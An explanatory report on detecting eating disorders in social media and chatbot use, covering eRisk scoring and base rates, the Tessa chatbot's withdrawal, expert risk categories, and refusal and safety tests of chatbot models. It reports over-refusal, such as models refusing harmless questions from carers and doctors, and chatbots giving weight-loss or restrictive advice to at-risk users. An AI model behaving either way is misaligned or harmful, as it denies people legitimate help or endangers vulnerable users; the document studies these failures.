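The penalty for a correct flag after k posts is 1 − 1/(1 + e^(k − o)), where o is a chosen deadline, usually 5 or 50 posts. With a deadline of 50, the penalty is 0.007 after 45 posts, 0.5 after 50 and 0.993 after 55.

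In a hypothetical group of ten users, two have anorexia. A detector flags one of the two after 40 posts, misses the other and wrongly flags one of the eight controls. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. With a deadline of 50 posts, the penalty is almost 0 for the correct flag, 1 for the miss and 0.13 for the false flag. ERDE is the average penalty over all ten users, 1.13 / 10, or 0.113. If the correct flag comes after 60 posts instead, its penalty is the same as for a miss and ERDE rises to 0.213, while the other three scores stay the same.

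The five-post deadline made little sense in 2018. The first instalment for someone with anorexia contained about 42 posts on average, so most correct flags were late even if a team made them at the first opportunity. A system that never flagged anyone would have had an ERDE of 12.8% with this deadline. The best submission scored 11.4%, and the one with the best F1 scored 12.0%. *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018), by the team with the best F1, argues that the five-post version of ERDE is not a meaningful measure for the competition.

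ERDE has a more serious flaw for anyone worried about false positives. Losada and Crestani suggest setting the penalty for a false flag equal to the share of cases in the data, so each false flag counts less when cases are rarer, which is when false flags are more numerous. In 2018, one missed case counted as much as about eight false flags. At a base rate of 1%, it would count as much as 100.

Under this rule, flagging everyone immediately always gives a lower error than flagging no one. If p is the share of cases, the error is p × (1 − p) for flagging everyone and p for flagging no one. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2024* (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2024) shows this in the 2024 results. One team's submission flagged practically everyone, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.12, and had an ERDE of 0.10 with the 50-post deadline. Submissions that found no cases had an ERDE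 of 0.12.

The scoring probably shaped what teams built. In *A Time-Aware Approach to Early Detection of Anorexia*, Thompson and Errecalde (2024) describe one system they trained directly to minimise ERDE and another for which they treated precision and speed as separate goals. In a test where 12% of people were cases, their team's three submissions each found at least 96% of the cases, but between 58% and 65% of the flags were wrong. At a base rate of 1%, about 95% of the flags would be wrong.

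In 2019 the organisers added a score that multiplies F1 by a speed factor. This factor falls gradually as a system needs more posts to correctly flag someone, while false flags still count fully in F1. The system with the best F1 in 2024 typically needed 14 posts to make a correct flag, which reduced its score from 0.79 to 0.75.

### The winning systems at a realistic base rate

Nine institutions made 35 submissions to the 2018 anorexia task. The one with the highest F1, from a Dortmund-led team, had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.83. It found 34 of the 41 cases and wrongly flagged 5 of the 279 controls, for a specificity of 98.2%. Losada and colleagues called the results promising and concluded that automatic early-alert tools for eating disorders were feasible.

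Most of the 2018 systems decided late, after receiving all or nearly all of the ten instalments. Judging by its ERDE, even the Dortmund system made 13 or 14 of its 34 correct flags after the 50-post deadline.

The 2019 test was larger, with 73 cases among 815 people. *UNSL at eRisk 2019* (Burdisso, Errecalde and Montes-y-Gómez, 2019) lists the leading results, with a best F1 of 0.71. During training, the team's own system gives each word a value between 0 and 1 for how exclusive it is to posts by people with anorexia, and another value for the controls. As a person posts, the system adds up both sets of values and flags the person once the anorexia total is higher. On average, it did so after two or three posts. One version found 92% of the cases, with a precision of 31%.

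Burdisso and colleagues thought it reasonable to favour recall because "every positive subject not detected is a life at risk". That reasoning holds only if a flag leads to help and a false flag does little damage. A running total based on a person's words mostly measures what they write about, so a dietitian or a worried sister could pass the threshold just by continuing to write about anorexia.

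Different systems came first on different measures, so the winner in the table is the system with the highest F1 each year. Each winner's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, and only the base rate changes.

| Year | Cases / controls | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags in the test | At a 1% base rate | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 41 / 279 | 0.85 | 83% | 98% | 87% | 32% | 2.3% |
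| 2019 | 73 / 742 | 0.71 | 79% | 96% | 64% | 15–16% | 0.9% |
| 2024 | 92 / 692 | 0.79 | 97% | 94% | 67% | 13% | 0.8% |

Among a million users at a base rate of 1%, the 2018 winner would correctly flag about 8,300 people and wrongly flag 17,700. Its precision would fall from 87% to 32%, and its F1 from 0.85 to 0.46. Ranking systems by F1 can also be misleading at this base rate. The 2024 winner has a higher F1 than the 2019 winner, but a slightly larger share of its flags would be wrong.

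The 1% column overstates the share of correct flags, because 1% is roughly the rate for all eating disorders together and these systems looked for anorexia. The rate to use for anorexia depends on what the label means. Someone who writes "I was diagnosed" may have recovered years ago, so the label is closer to having ever had anorexia, and 0.80% of US adults have had it. At that rate, 27% of the 2018 winner's flags would be correct. At the past-year rate of anorexia, 0.05%, only 2.3% would be correct.

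The specificity behind these figures is uncertain. With only five false flags among 279 controls, the actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 4.1%. At a base rate of 1%, that means between 17% and 59% of flags would be correct. The 2018 winner was also the best of 35 submissions tested on the same 320 people, so luck probably accounts for some of its lead.

The choice of controls probably made the task easier too. Losada and colleagues speculate that the anorexia test may have included fewer people who discuss the illness without having it than the depression test, where the best F1 was only 0.64. They also speculate that people with anorexia may have posted about little besides eating and weight. Either would produce the spectrum effect seen in the first SCOFF study. Suppose that a tenth of unaffected chatbot users often discuss diet or weight, and that the system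 wrongly flags 15% of them and 1.8% of the other unaffected users. At a base rate of 1%, the share of flags that are correct would drop from 32% to 21%.

Mislabelled controls would shift the estimate in the other direction. If the controls had eating disorders at the ordinary adult rate, three or four of the 279 were ill, and some of the five flags counted as false may have been correct. The effect would be smaller for anorexia alone, but with only five such flags, relabelling even one changes the estimate noticeably.

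The competition counts people rather than messages, so its false positive rate already covers a control's whole history, an average of 543 posts. A company that flagged single messages would accumulate false positives over a history that long. The organisers also had systems rank users by estimated risk, so that an expert could start at the top of the list. In 2024, the ten users ranked highest by the team with the best F1 all had anorexia, even when the system had seen only one post from each person. Such a ranking is useful to a clinician with time to review ten people, but in a population with fewer cases, unaffected people would appear higher on the list.

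### Who announces a diagnosis

The anorexia group included only people who had a diagnosis, mentioned it in public and worded it clearly enough for a search to find. Many people with an eating disorder have no diagnosis, including most of those in the Danish survey of 18-year-olds. People who hide their illness, or don't recognise it, could enter the eRisk data only as controls.

People probably write differently after a diagnosis, because they have often learned clinical vocabulary and may discuss treatment or advise others. Losada and Crestani deleted the post announcing the diagnosis but kept everything else, and when the diagnosis was several years old, most of a person's posts came after it. A system trained on those posts could learn to recognise how people write after diagnosis, which is of little use for early detection. *RSDD-Time* (2018) addresses this problem for depression with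 598 Reddit posts that announce a diagnosis, labelled by hand to show how recent the diagnosis was and whether the condition was still present. Similar labels would help separate current from past anorexia, but they would still depend on what people choose to say.

Suppose, for example, that one in ten people with an eating disorder would announce it, and that a detector finds 83% of them but only 40% of the rest. Its sensitivity would be 83% when tested on people who announced a diagnosis, but 44% across everyone with an eating disorder. At a base rate of 1% and with the 2018 winner's specificity, 20% of flags would be correct instead of 32%. The number of missed cases would change more, rising from about 1,700 to 5,600 per million users.

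### A test on diagnosed patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, checked what happens when a model trained on substitute labels meets patients whom clinicians have diagnosed. The illness was schizophrenia. They trained three models on Twitter users, each with a different stand-in for a diagnosis:

- The affiliation model used 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation.
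- The self-report model used 412 people who said that they had a diagnosis.
- The appraised model used 153 people whose statements psychiatrists had read and judged genuine.

A fourth model was trained on social media archives that 68 patients and 46 healthy volunteers had agreed to share. Clinicians had confirmed the patients' diagnoses through assessments that included a structured interview. All four models were then tested on the same 29 new people (20 patients and 9 healthy volunteers).

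The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | AUC on its own kind of data | AUC on the 29 new people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
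| Appraised | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Patient | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The self-report model, which is the closest to eRisk's method, flagged 60% of the patients and 78% of the healthy people, so a flag from it was slight evidence against schizophrenia. The affiliation model had performed best on its own data but did worst on the new people. It had learned to treat words such as "mental" and "health" as signs of illness, and it flagged a healthy person who used them in passing. The appraised model missed a patient who posted mainly about travel and hobbies.

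These results suggest a problem but don't reliably measure its size. With 20 patients and 9 controls, a model that guessed at random would usually have an AUC between about 0.27 and 0.73, so 0.38 is consistent with guessing. The comparison also favoured the patient model. The other three were trained on Twitter posts, but 99% of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook, and only the patient model had trained on posts from the same source. Ernala and colleagues found the language on the two platforms similar, but the change of platform may still have caused part of the drop. Schizophrenia may also affect writing differently from anorexia.

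Even so, the study shows that a good score on self-declared cases doesn't guarantee accuracy on patients. The eRisk anorexia tasks scored systems only against labels from Reddit, so they can't show how much accuracy would drop on patients with eating disorders.

### Questionnaires, conversations and newer models

From 2022 to 2024, eRisk ran a different eating disorder task with better labels. Reddit users filled in most of the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire, a standard form about the previous four weeks, and supplied their posting history. Systems had to predict each person's answers to 22 questions on a scale from 0 to 6. The organisers measured how often predictions were wrong and by how much, both for individual answers and for scores on restraint and on concerns about eating, shape and weight.

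This approach uses current symptoms instead of a past diagnosis, and it can include people who have never seen a doctor. But a questionnaire is a weaker reference standard than an interview, and the samples were small, with 28 people in 2022, 46 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. A test on 18 people can't establish a false positive rate of 1% or 2%.

eRisk has since moved away from eating disorders. All three tasks in 2025 concerned depression, as Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, explain. One of them gave systems whole discussion threads, including other people's replies, for 102 people with depression and 807 controls. In a pilot task, systems held a conversation with a language model playing a person and had to judge whether that person was depressed. *eRisk 2026* (2026) describes the tenth edition, which kept the emphasis on conversation and context. CLEF's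 *eRisk* page lists two depression tasks and one on symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

The conversational task is the closest eRisk has come to a chatbot conversation, because the detector can ask questions. But its labels are certain only because the people are simulated by a language model. A system that recognises depression in a simulated person may do worse with a real one who is embarrassed, joking or changing the subject.

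Research on large language models has concentrated on other conditions too. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Mental Health Disorder Detection* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on depression, anxiety, psychotic disorders and externalising disorders. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) calls eating disorders understudied and uses several language models together to label patients' accounts of weight stigma during treatment and Reddit posts about dieting and eating disorders. For the Reddit posts, people labelled a subset by hand and GPT-4o judged the models' labels.

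Those human labels are a sound way to check whether a model interprets a post correctly, but they don't show whether the post's author is ill. Two readers can agree that a post is about restrictive dieting and both be wrong about the person. Using GPT-4o as the judge adds a risk, because it may misinterpret the same posts as the models it evaluates.

*When PCOS Meets Eating Disorders* (2026) applies explainable AI to detecting eating disorders alongside polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition. It cites a meta-analysis that found increased odds of disordered eating in people with the syndrome. Focusing on a higher-risk group raises the base rate, so a larger share of a detector's flags will be correct even if the detector is no better, but it doesn't show which members of the group are ill.

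Newer models could still reduce false positives. A language model can distinguish a mother writing about her daughter from someone writing about herself, which a running total of words cannot. It can also classify posts without being trained on people who declared their own diagnoses, and so avoid picking up writing patterns particular to those people. But researchers still need to know who is ill to measure its accuracy. If they score it against stated diagnoses, a higher score may only mean that it is better at finding people who state their diagnoses.

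### From public posts to private chats

Sensitivity would tend to be lower in chatbot conversations than in eRisk's Reddit data. Reddit users write for other people, often in a forum devoted to their condition, whereas chatbot users mostly ask for something. A request for a recipe or an exercise plan reveals less about the person than a post about years of illness. The Reddit histories were also long, while a new chatbot user may have written three messages.

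Privacy may have the opposite effect if people tell a chatbot things they would never post. A chatbot can also ask a follow-up question when a message is unclear. The eRisk labels leave out people who would confide only in private, so the competition doesn't measure how well a detector would recognise them.

False positives would also change. A chatbot user may paste in a friend's message, draft a short story or ask for help with a psychology essay, and the text may contain first-person descriptions of an illness the user doesn't have. Random Reddit controls represent these users poorly. A company would have to measure its false positive rate on real chats, including many from people who write about food for ordinary reasons.

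Labels are also harder to get for chatbot conversations. Losada and Crestani could search Reddit because its posts are public and its terms allow research. Searching private chats for stated diagnoses would mean inspecting sensitive conversations, and it would again find only people who mention a diagnosis. Clinical interviews with consenting users would give better labels but cost far more. Losada and Crestani wrote that detection systems could never replace trained practitioners, and that the law should govern any widespread use, even on posts people had chosen to make public.

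## What clinicians notice and chatbots miss

Specialists in eating disorders learn to ask who wants information about food and why. A questionnaire score or posting history may not reveal either. Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, had no reliable way to tell who was asking or why. The association withdrew it in 2023 after it gave dieting advice to a woman who had asked how it helped people with eating disorders.

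### Tessa's trial and withdrawal

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the development of Tessa, a rule-based chatbot whose developers wrote its replies in advance. Tessa led users through an introduction and eight conversations on body image and related topics, based on cognitive behavioural therapy. The developers intended it for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one.

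They therefore screened applicants twice. Applicants had to report strong concerns about weight and shape on one questionnaire and show no sign of an eating disorder, even a subclinical one, on another. Women who tested positive on the second got information about treatment instead. That screen had a sensitivity of 90% for anorexia but only 55% for purging disorder (purging without binges), so about 45 of every 100 applicants with purging disorder would have passed it.

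*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) randomly assigned 700 high-risk women to Tessa or a waiting list. Concerns about weight and shape fell by about 0.2 standard deviations more in the Tessa group, a small effect that was still present after six months. The Tessa group also had about twice the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder (odds ratio 2.13 at six months, confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how strongly women held thinness as an ideal.

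MDedge reports that the association then agreed to offer the chatbot, Tessa, on its website. Most adults who took the online screen on that site tested positive for an eating disorder, which would have excluded them from the trial. Screening had been inconsistent even during development, when 2,199 of Tessa's 2,409 users arrived through social media and 210 through the screening survey.

Chan and colleagues found both missed risks and false alarms in the early transcripts. When Tessa asked one user for a healthy-eating goal, the user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them. Another user wrote that negative talk about bodies was "only hurting myself". Those words set off a crisis module, which asked about suicidal thoughts and trapped the user in a loop until they gave up. The developers rewrote the congratulations but left the crisis module on, accepting some false alarms in case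 it caught a real emergency.

KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* reports that Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a generative AI question-and-answer feature in 2022. Tessa could then compose answers that no specialist had reviewed. Cass said its contract covered the change, but the association said nobody had told it and it would never have agreed. Generative AI may not explain every bad answer. In October 2022 an eating disorder specialist complained that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass said this text was scripted, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led Tessa's development, said her team hadn't written it.

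In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa, which gave her tips on losing weight. The tips reminded her of what she had heard at Weight Watchers when she was ten. The association disabled Tessa on 30 May, while closing the human helpline that Tessa was supposed to replace.

Maxwell acknowledged that the advice might sound benign to most people. It becomes harmful when trying to lose weight is already part of the reader's illness, because it gives them a target and what looks like expert approval for pursuing it. People with anorexia may also treat a general guideline as a rule. Tessa in effect answered every visitor as if they were well, so each ill visitor was a missed case. Nobody has counted how many users its advice harmed, but the episode shows that missing a case can cause harm as well as lose a chance to help.

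Rule-based chatbots such as JEM are still in use. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, 2026) reports high satisfaction among 230 users who chose to fill in a survey. The evaluation covered satisfaction, mood and body image, so it can't show how often JEM fails to detect signs of illness.

### Seven kinds of risk

Winecoff and Klyman (2025), in *From Symptoms to Systems*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates, including Maxwell and Fitzsimmons-Craft. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Winecoff labelled passages in the transcripts that matched known risks, added labels for new ones, and worked with Klyman to group them. The experts then commented on a draft. The result was seven categories of risk:

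- general diet and health advice from a chatbot that doesn't know who is asking
- encouragement of disordered eating
- help with hiding symptoms
- "thinspiration", meaning images or text that make extreme thinness or dieting seem desirable
- support for a user's negative beliefs about themselves
- too much attention to the body, for instance in a relaxation exercise that dwells on the stomach
- narrow ideas about who gets eating disorders

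Filters that look for openly dangerous requests will miss much of this. Winecoff and Klyman cite an early AI safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, which counted eating disorder content only when it promoted intentional self-harm. The benchmark explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image, although both are known risk factors.

Clinicians use tone, personal history and body language to judge what a question about food means. When a patient asks why they need to eat so much, a clinician may respond to the anxiety behind the question rather than argue about nutrition. A chatbot usually has only the words, so it may not be able to tell whether a question about the warning signs of an eating disorder in a teenager comes from a parent or from the teenager. One psychologist pointed out that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes and the healthiest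 choice for someone with anorexia.

Some cues emerge only over many conversations, none of which is alarming on its own. Winecoff and Klyman note that software would have to store more personal data to find these patterns, and that current methods of detecting emotion are unreliable.

These categories are the informed opinion of experts whom Winecoff and Klyman recruited through their own contacts and further referrals. The interviews can't be used to estimate how often each risk occurs. The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful, so they might label the same conversation differently. Clinicians also learn what a cue means mostly from patients, so a remark that usually signals illness in a clinic may rarely do so among a chatbot's users.

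### Testing the cues on chatbots

*Food Noise & False Safety* tested how three chatbot models responded when researchers varied such cues one at a time. The researchers first asked eating disorder clinicians which requests worried them and how patients used chatbots. The clinicians said some patients disguise their requests, for example by claiming a doctor has approved them. They also wanted chatbots to distinguish an ordinary remark about staying in because the user is sad from one about staying in to punish themselves for eating.

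Each prompt combined a context with a request, and the researchers graded each part as neutral or risky. "I want to eat well" was a neutral context, while any mention of an eating disorder made the context risky. Requests for a meal suggestion were neutral, but requests for a severely restrictive plan or to eat something that isn't food were risky. The researchers produced 11,712 prompts by varying the disorder, gender, food and wording.

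They gave these to three small open-weight models from 2024: Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then used a set of rules to sort the replies into no refusal, partial refusal (a warning followed by the advice) and total refusal. The table shows the share of replies that were total refusals.

| Context | Request | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disorder mentioned | Neutral | 0% | 5% | 0% |
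| No disorder mentioned | Risky | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Disorder mentioned | Neutral | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Disorder mentioned | Risky | 70% | 83% | 97% |

The models reacted far more to the name of a disorder than to the danger of the request. This is a serious weakness because many people with an eating disorder won't name it. If they ask for a severe diet, their prompt falls in the second row, where the models rarely refused.

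One clinician, a co-author of the paper, judged the safety of 268 replies. The paper's headline figure of 44.7% safe covers only the 208 replies that gave advice. The clinician rated all 60 full refusals as safe, which brings the overall share to 57%. When the context was neutral and the request risky, 71% of replies were unsafe. Even when both were neutral, about 30% of the advice from Gemma and Llama was unsafe, as was 4% of Qwen's. "Unsafe" meant that a reply could plausibly sustain disordered eating, so many of these replies might have done no harm to an ordinary user.

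The sample is a poor guide to the full set of replies. Qwen refused none of the 45 sampled prompts that mentioned a disorder, although it refused about half or more of such prompts overall. The researchers also counted "food noise", language that might encourage a preoccupation with food, and found it in nearly all the replies that gave advice. But their word lists include "fresh", "small", "sliced" and "vegetables", which would appear in almost any recipe.

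The experiment also provides little evidence about false positives. All but 816 of the 11,712 prompts (93%) mentioned a disorder, whereas perhaps 1% of a chatbot's users have one. Under the clinician's ratings, a model that refused everything would probably have earned a perfect safety score. Gemma refused 5% of the prompts in which both parts were neutral. Declining harmless requests is called over-refusal, and 5% is also the false positive rate of the hypothetical detector with 95% specificity.

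Newer models have similar difficulty when users don't mention their illness. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 real questions from a pro-anorexia forum to GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. They asked each question alone and with short invented profiles of the user, and had Claude grade the replies on Winecoff and Klyman's seven categories. High-risk replies were about twice as common without a profile. When a profile mentioned an eating disorder, the average safety score rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100. The models could evidently give safer answers, but often didn't when the only clues were in the question.

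A clinician who checked some of the grades agreed with Claude 74% of the time. In most of the disagreements, Claude had rated the risk lower, so the scores may be too generous. Wang and colleagues didn't test any questions from ordinary users, so a model that treated everyone as ill could have done well here too. Both experiments used open-weight models, and companies such as Anthropic publish separate test results for their own models.

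### The same words from people who are well

A detector that picks up subtler cues will also flag more people who have ordinary reasons to write about food, including some who write "I have to plan everything I eat this week."

| Who writes it | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| A marathon runner | There is a race on Sunday |
| Someone with diabetes | Meals have to fit around medication and blood sugar |
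| Someone who has had weight-loss surgery | The hospital has given instructions for each stage of recovery |
| Someone fasting for Ramadan | Meals have to come before dawn or after sunset |
| The parent of a child with anorexia | The family is sharing the meals in the child's treatment plan |
| A psychologist | A patient said it, and it belongs in a case report |
| A novelist | A character is speaking |
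| Someone with anorexia | An unplanned meal would be frightening |

None of the studies above measured how often detectors wrongly flag these groups, but a hypothetical example gives an idea of the problem. Suppose that 30% of people with an eating disorder write a sentence like this in a given month, and 3% of everyone else does. Among a million users with a base rate of 1%, 3,000 people with an eating disorder and 29,700 people without one would write it. Although the sentence is ten times as common among people with an eating disorder, 91% of those who write it would not have one.

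More context would help. If another remark, such as dread of eating at a friend's house, were also ten times as common among ill people and independent of the first, the chance of illness would rise to about 50%. Real cues overlap, so the true figure would be lower. The most useful follow-up may be to ask what happens when the plan falls through. A runner would probably be annoyed, whereas someone with anorexia might panic or feel they had to make up for it.

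People can often easily state a medical or religious reason for planning meals, and a chatbot could ask for it. But having a reason doesn't rule out an eating disorder. Athletes in sports that reward leanness and people with type 1 diabetes are at higher risk than most people, so a detector that excluded everyone who mentioned training or insulin would miss some of the people it is most important to find.

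Carers, clinicians and novelists pose a different problem because they may describe a real or realistic illness that isn't their own. *Food Noise & False Safety* classed every prompt from a self-described doctor, or from someone asking for a friend, as a "false disclosure". Gemma refused 97% of the doctor prompts and all 72 of the friend prompts, while Qwen refused 6% and 15%. At those rates, Gemma would turn away nearly every real doctor and worried friend who wrote this way, and Qwen would answer most people who used the claim as a cover. A chatbot can't check the claim, but it could advise a carer on how to support someone and still withhold a restrictive diet.

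### People in recovery

Someone in recovery who plans a week's meals may be following a dietitian's advice or returning to old habits. The right label for this behavior is unclear even to someone who knows the person's full history.

In the US interviews, for every adult who had had anorexia in the past year, 15 others had had it only before then. If a detector flagged all 16, its precision would be 6% for anorexia in the past year and 100% for any history of anorexia.

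The better definition depends on what the flag does. If it makes a chatbot leave calorie targets out of a recipe, a history of anorexia is probably reason enough to set it. But if someone else will read the flag as a sign that the person is ill now, 15 of those 16 flags could be wrong. A company that stores one label for both purposes will make mistakes with one of them.

Excessive caution can also harm people in recovery. Winecoff and Klyman cite research on social media users whose posts about recovery were removed by moderators. These users described losing community and autonomy, which can make recovery harder. Chatbots could cause similar harm by refusing to discuss food with anyone who mentions a past illness.

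In one prompt from *Food Noise & False Safety*, someone with anorexia asks whether they can eat butter. Answering "yes" may encourage the person to keep seeking permission, which can be part of the illness, but refusing to answer may seem to confirm that butter is dangerous. The clinician rated refusals as safe, but the specialists consulted for the same study thought that only pointing people to standard resources might not be enough. They suggested adding some reflective conversation, which is closer to what a therapist would do.

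### Who is likely to be missed

The stereotype of someone with an eating disorder is a thin, young, white woman. Several of Winecoff and Klyman's experts thought chatbots would repeat it and overlook everyone else. Maxwell said that weight-loss advice given to people in larger bodies had helped leave her undiagnosed for 19 years. In *A qualitative study of perceived social barriers to care for eating disorders*, two African American patients described clinicians who dismissed their symptoms, apparently because of their race. These accounts show how cases can be missed but don't measure how often that happens.

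Studies that measured differences in care give a mixed picture:

- *The impact of weight and race on perceptions of anorexia nervosa* cites evidence that people from racial and ethnic minorities are half as likely as White people to receive a diagnosis or treatment for their eating disorder.
- *Who gets treated for an eating disorder?* cites a large survey in which Asian and Hispanic students were more likely than White students to have symptoms but less likely to have a diagnosis. Its own sample showed no link between race and treatment, but included very few women who weren't White.
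- *Screening High School Students for Eating Disorders* found no link between race and past treatment after accounting for symptoms, though its groups may have been too small to reveal one.

*Associations Between Eating Disorders and Sociodemographic Factors in Adolescent Patients* cites research showing that eating disorders are also underdiagnosed among men, poorer people and people at higher weights. The research that might correct the stereotype is itself limited. *Recruitment strategies to increase racial and ethnic diversity in anorexia nervosa* cites a review in which only 44% of eating disorder studies reported participants' race or ethnicity, and about 72% of the participants in those studies were White.

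The best measurements for chatbots come from Wang and colleagues, who changed the user's race, gender or body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) while keeping the question the same. Gemma's and GLM's replies scored about 15 points higher for safety when the user had a low BMI, and Qwen's scored 25 points higher. Replies to women scored higher than replies to men, and replies to White users scored higher than replies to Black or Asian users, but these gaps were generally under five points.

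Some extra caution with low-BMI users is reasonable, because low weight can be a sign of anorexia. But every question came from a pro-anorexia forum, and a higher weight doesn't make dangerous advice safe. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Claude could see the profiles when it graded the replies. The clinician checked only replies to questions without profiles, so nobody tested whether Claude graded replies to larger and thinner users by the same standard.

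The results in *Food Noise & False Safety* fit the stereotype less closely. Llama refused 67% of prompts from men and 57% from women, while the other two models' refusal rates for men and women differed by about one percentage point. The type of disorder mattered more. Llama refused 82% of prompts that mentioned anorexia nervosa but only 41% of those that mentioned binge-eating disorder, which is far more common. Neither experiment varied the user's age, so the concern about older people is based on expert opinion.

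Errors can be unequal even without a stereotype, because base rates differ between groups. The table shows the hypothetical detector's results for half a million women and half a million men at England's rates (1.9% and 0.5%), and then with a stricter threshold for men.

| Group | Sensitivity / specificity | Ill and flagged | Ill and missed | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
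| Women | 90% / 95% | 8,550 | 950 | 24,525 | 26% |
| Men, same threshold | 90% / 95% | 2,250 | 250 | 24,875 | 8% |
| Men, stricter threshold | 73% / 99% | 1,825 | 675 | 4,975 | 27% |

With the same threshold for both sexes, the detector finds the same share of ill men and ill women, but a flag is much less likely to be correct for a man. The stricter threshold for men makes flags about equally reliable for both sexes, but it misses 27% of ill men instead of 10%. No threshold for this detector can equalise both measures without changing the women's results.

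Underdiagnosis makes it harder to choose a threshold. If a company estimates base rates from medical records, and doctors overlook eating disorders in men more often than in women, the disorders will look rarer in men than they are. The company might then require stronger evidence before flagging men, and so miss more of those at risk. Checking the results against the same records would not reveal the problem.

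## Anthropic's tests on disordered eating

Anthropic tests its Claude models on disordered eating before release. It publishes the results in system cards, documents that describe each model's abilities and risks. One score measures how often Claude avoids giving harmful help, and another measures how often it refuses harmless questions.

### Risky and benign prompts

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two sets of written prompts. The risky set includes requests for dangerously low calorie targets and for ways to hide food restriction. The benign set includes general questions about nutrition, body image, treatment, and recovery. Claude sees one message and gives one reply, which Anthropic calls a single-turn test.

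For the risky set, Anthropic reports the share of replies that did not facilitate the requested harm. For the benign set, it reports the over-refusal rate, which is the share of prompts the model "declined to engage" with. Both sets are in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

Anthropic runs each test in two settings. In the API, the interface that other companies use to build Claude into their products, Claude receives only the test prompt. In claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot, a system prompt (standing instructions from Anthropic) comes before the user's messages. Neither setting includes the extra safeguards that Anthropic runs in its real products, such as automatic checks on live conversations.

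### Results during 2026

The evaluation grew over the year. In February, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covered eating disorders in less than a page. Anthropic began scoring disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm in April, with Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of that model's card.

The table shows the results for five later models. The Opus 4.8 results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and the rest come from the Fable 5.1 card.

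| Model | Harmless replies to risky prompts, API | Harmless replies, claude.ai | Refusals of benign prompts, API | Refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 97.70% | 99.70% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Sonnet 5 | 97.07% | 99.55% | 0.09% | 0.31% |
| Fable 5 | 97.88% | 99.64% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 96.89% | 99.67% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Fable 5.1 | 95.69% | 99.43% | 0% | 0% |

The system prompt makes more difference than the choice of model, reducing Fable 5.1's share of harmful replies from 4.31% to 0.57%. Products that other companies build on the API don't get this prompt automatically. Anthropic encourages developers to write similar instructions if people struggling with eating or body image may use their product.

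Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's single-turn results as comparable to those of Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5. But on the API, 4.31% of Fable 5.1's replies were harmful, compared with 2.12% for Mythos 5, and the margins of error don't overlap. On claude.ai, the difference is small enough to be chance.

Some of these failures occurred in answers meant to reduce harm. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 sometimes included personal numerical targets in such answers in conversations about disordered eating.

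Small differences between cards mean little because Anthropic keeps revising the tests. Fable 5's over-refusal rate on claude.ai was 0.02% in the July card and 0% in the September card. Across all 16 policy areas, its share of harmful replies on claude.ai fell from 1.49% to 0.46% between the two cards. Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of the evaluation.

Pooling the languages may also hide a weakness in one of them. If each language had the same number of prompts, an overall failure rate of 4.31% could mean about 4% in every language, or about 30% in one and none in the other six.

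Anthropic has since released newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports that the model's mental health results were comparable to those of Opus 5 and that it rarely refused benign requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, so the model in the last row of the table is recent but not current.

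### Longer conversations

The July and September cards give no rates on disordered eating for conversations of several messages. Instead, Anthropic's policy experts read test conversations and describe what they saw.

Opus 5 wrote longer replies than earlier models and more often suggested professional self-help resources suited to the user's pattern of eating. It also more often calculated calorie totals and body mass index, usually to convince someone that they were seriously under-eating. Anthropic considered these calculations well-intentioned but acknowledged that eating disorder experts advise against drawing attention to such numbers.

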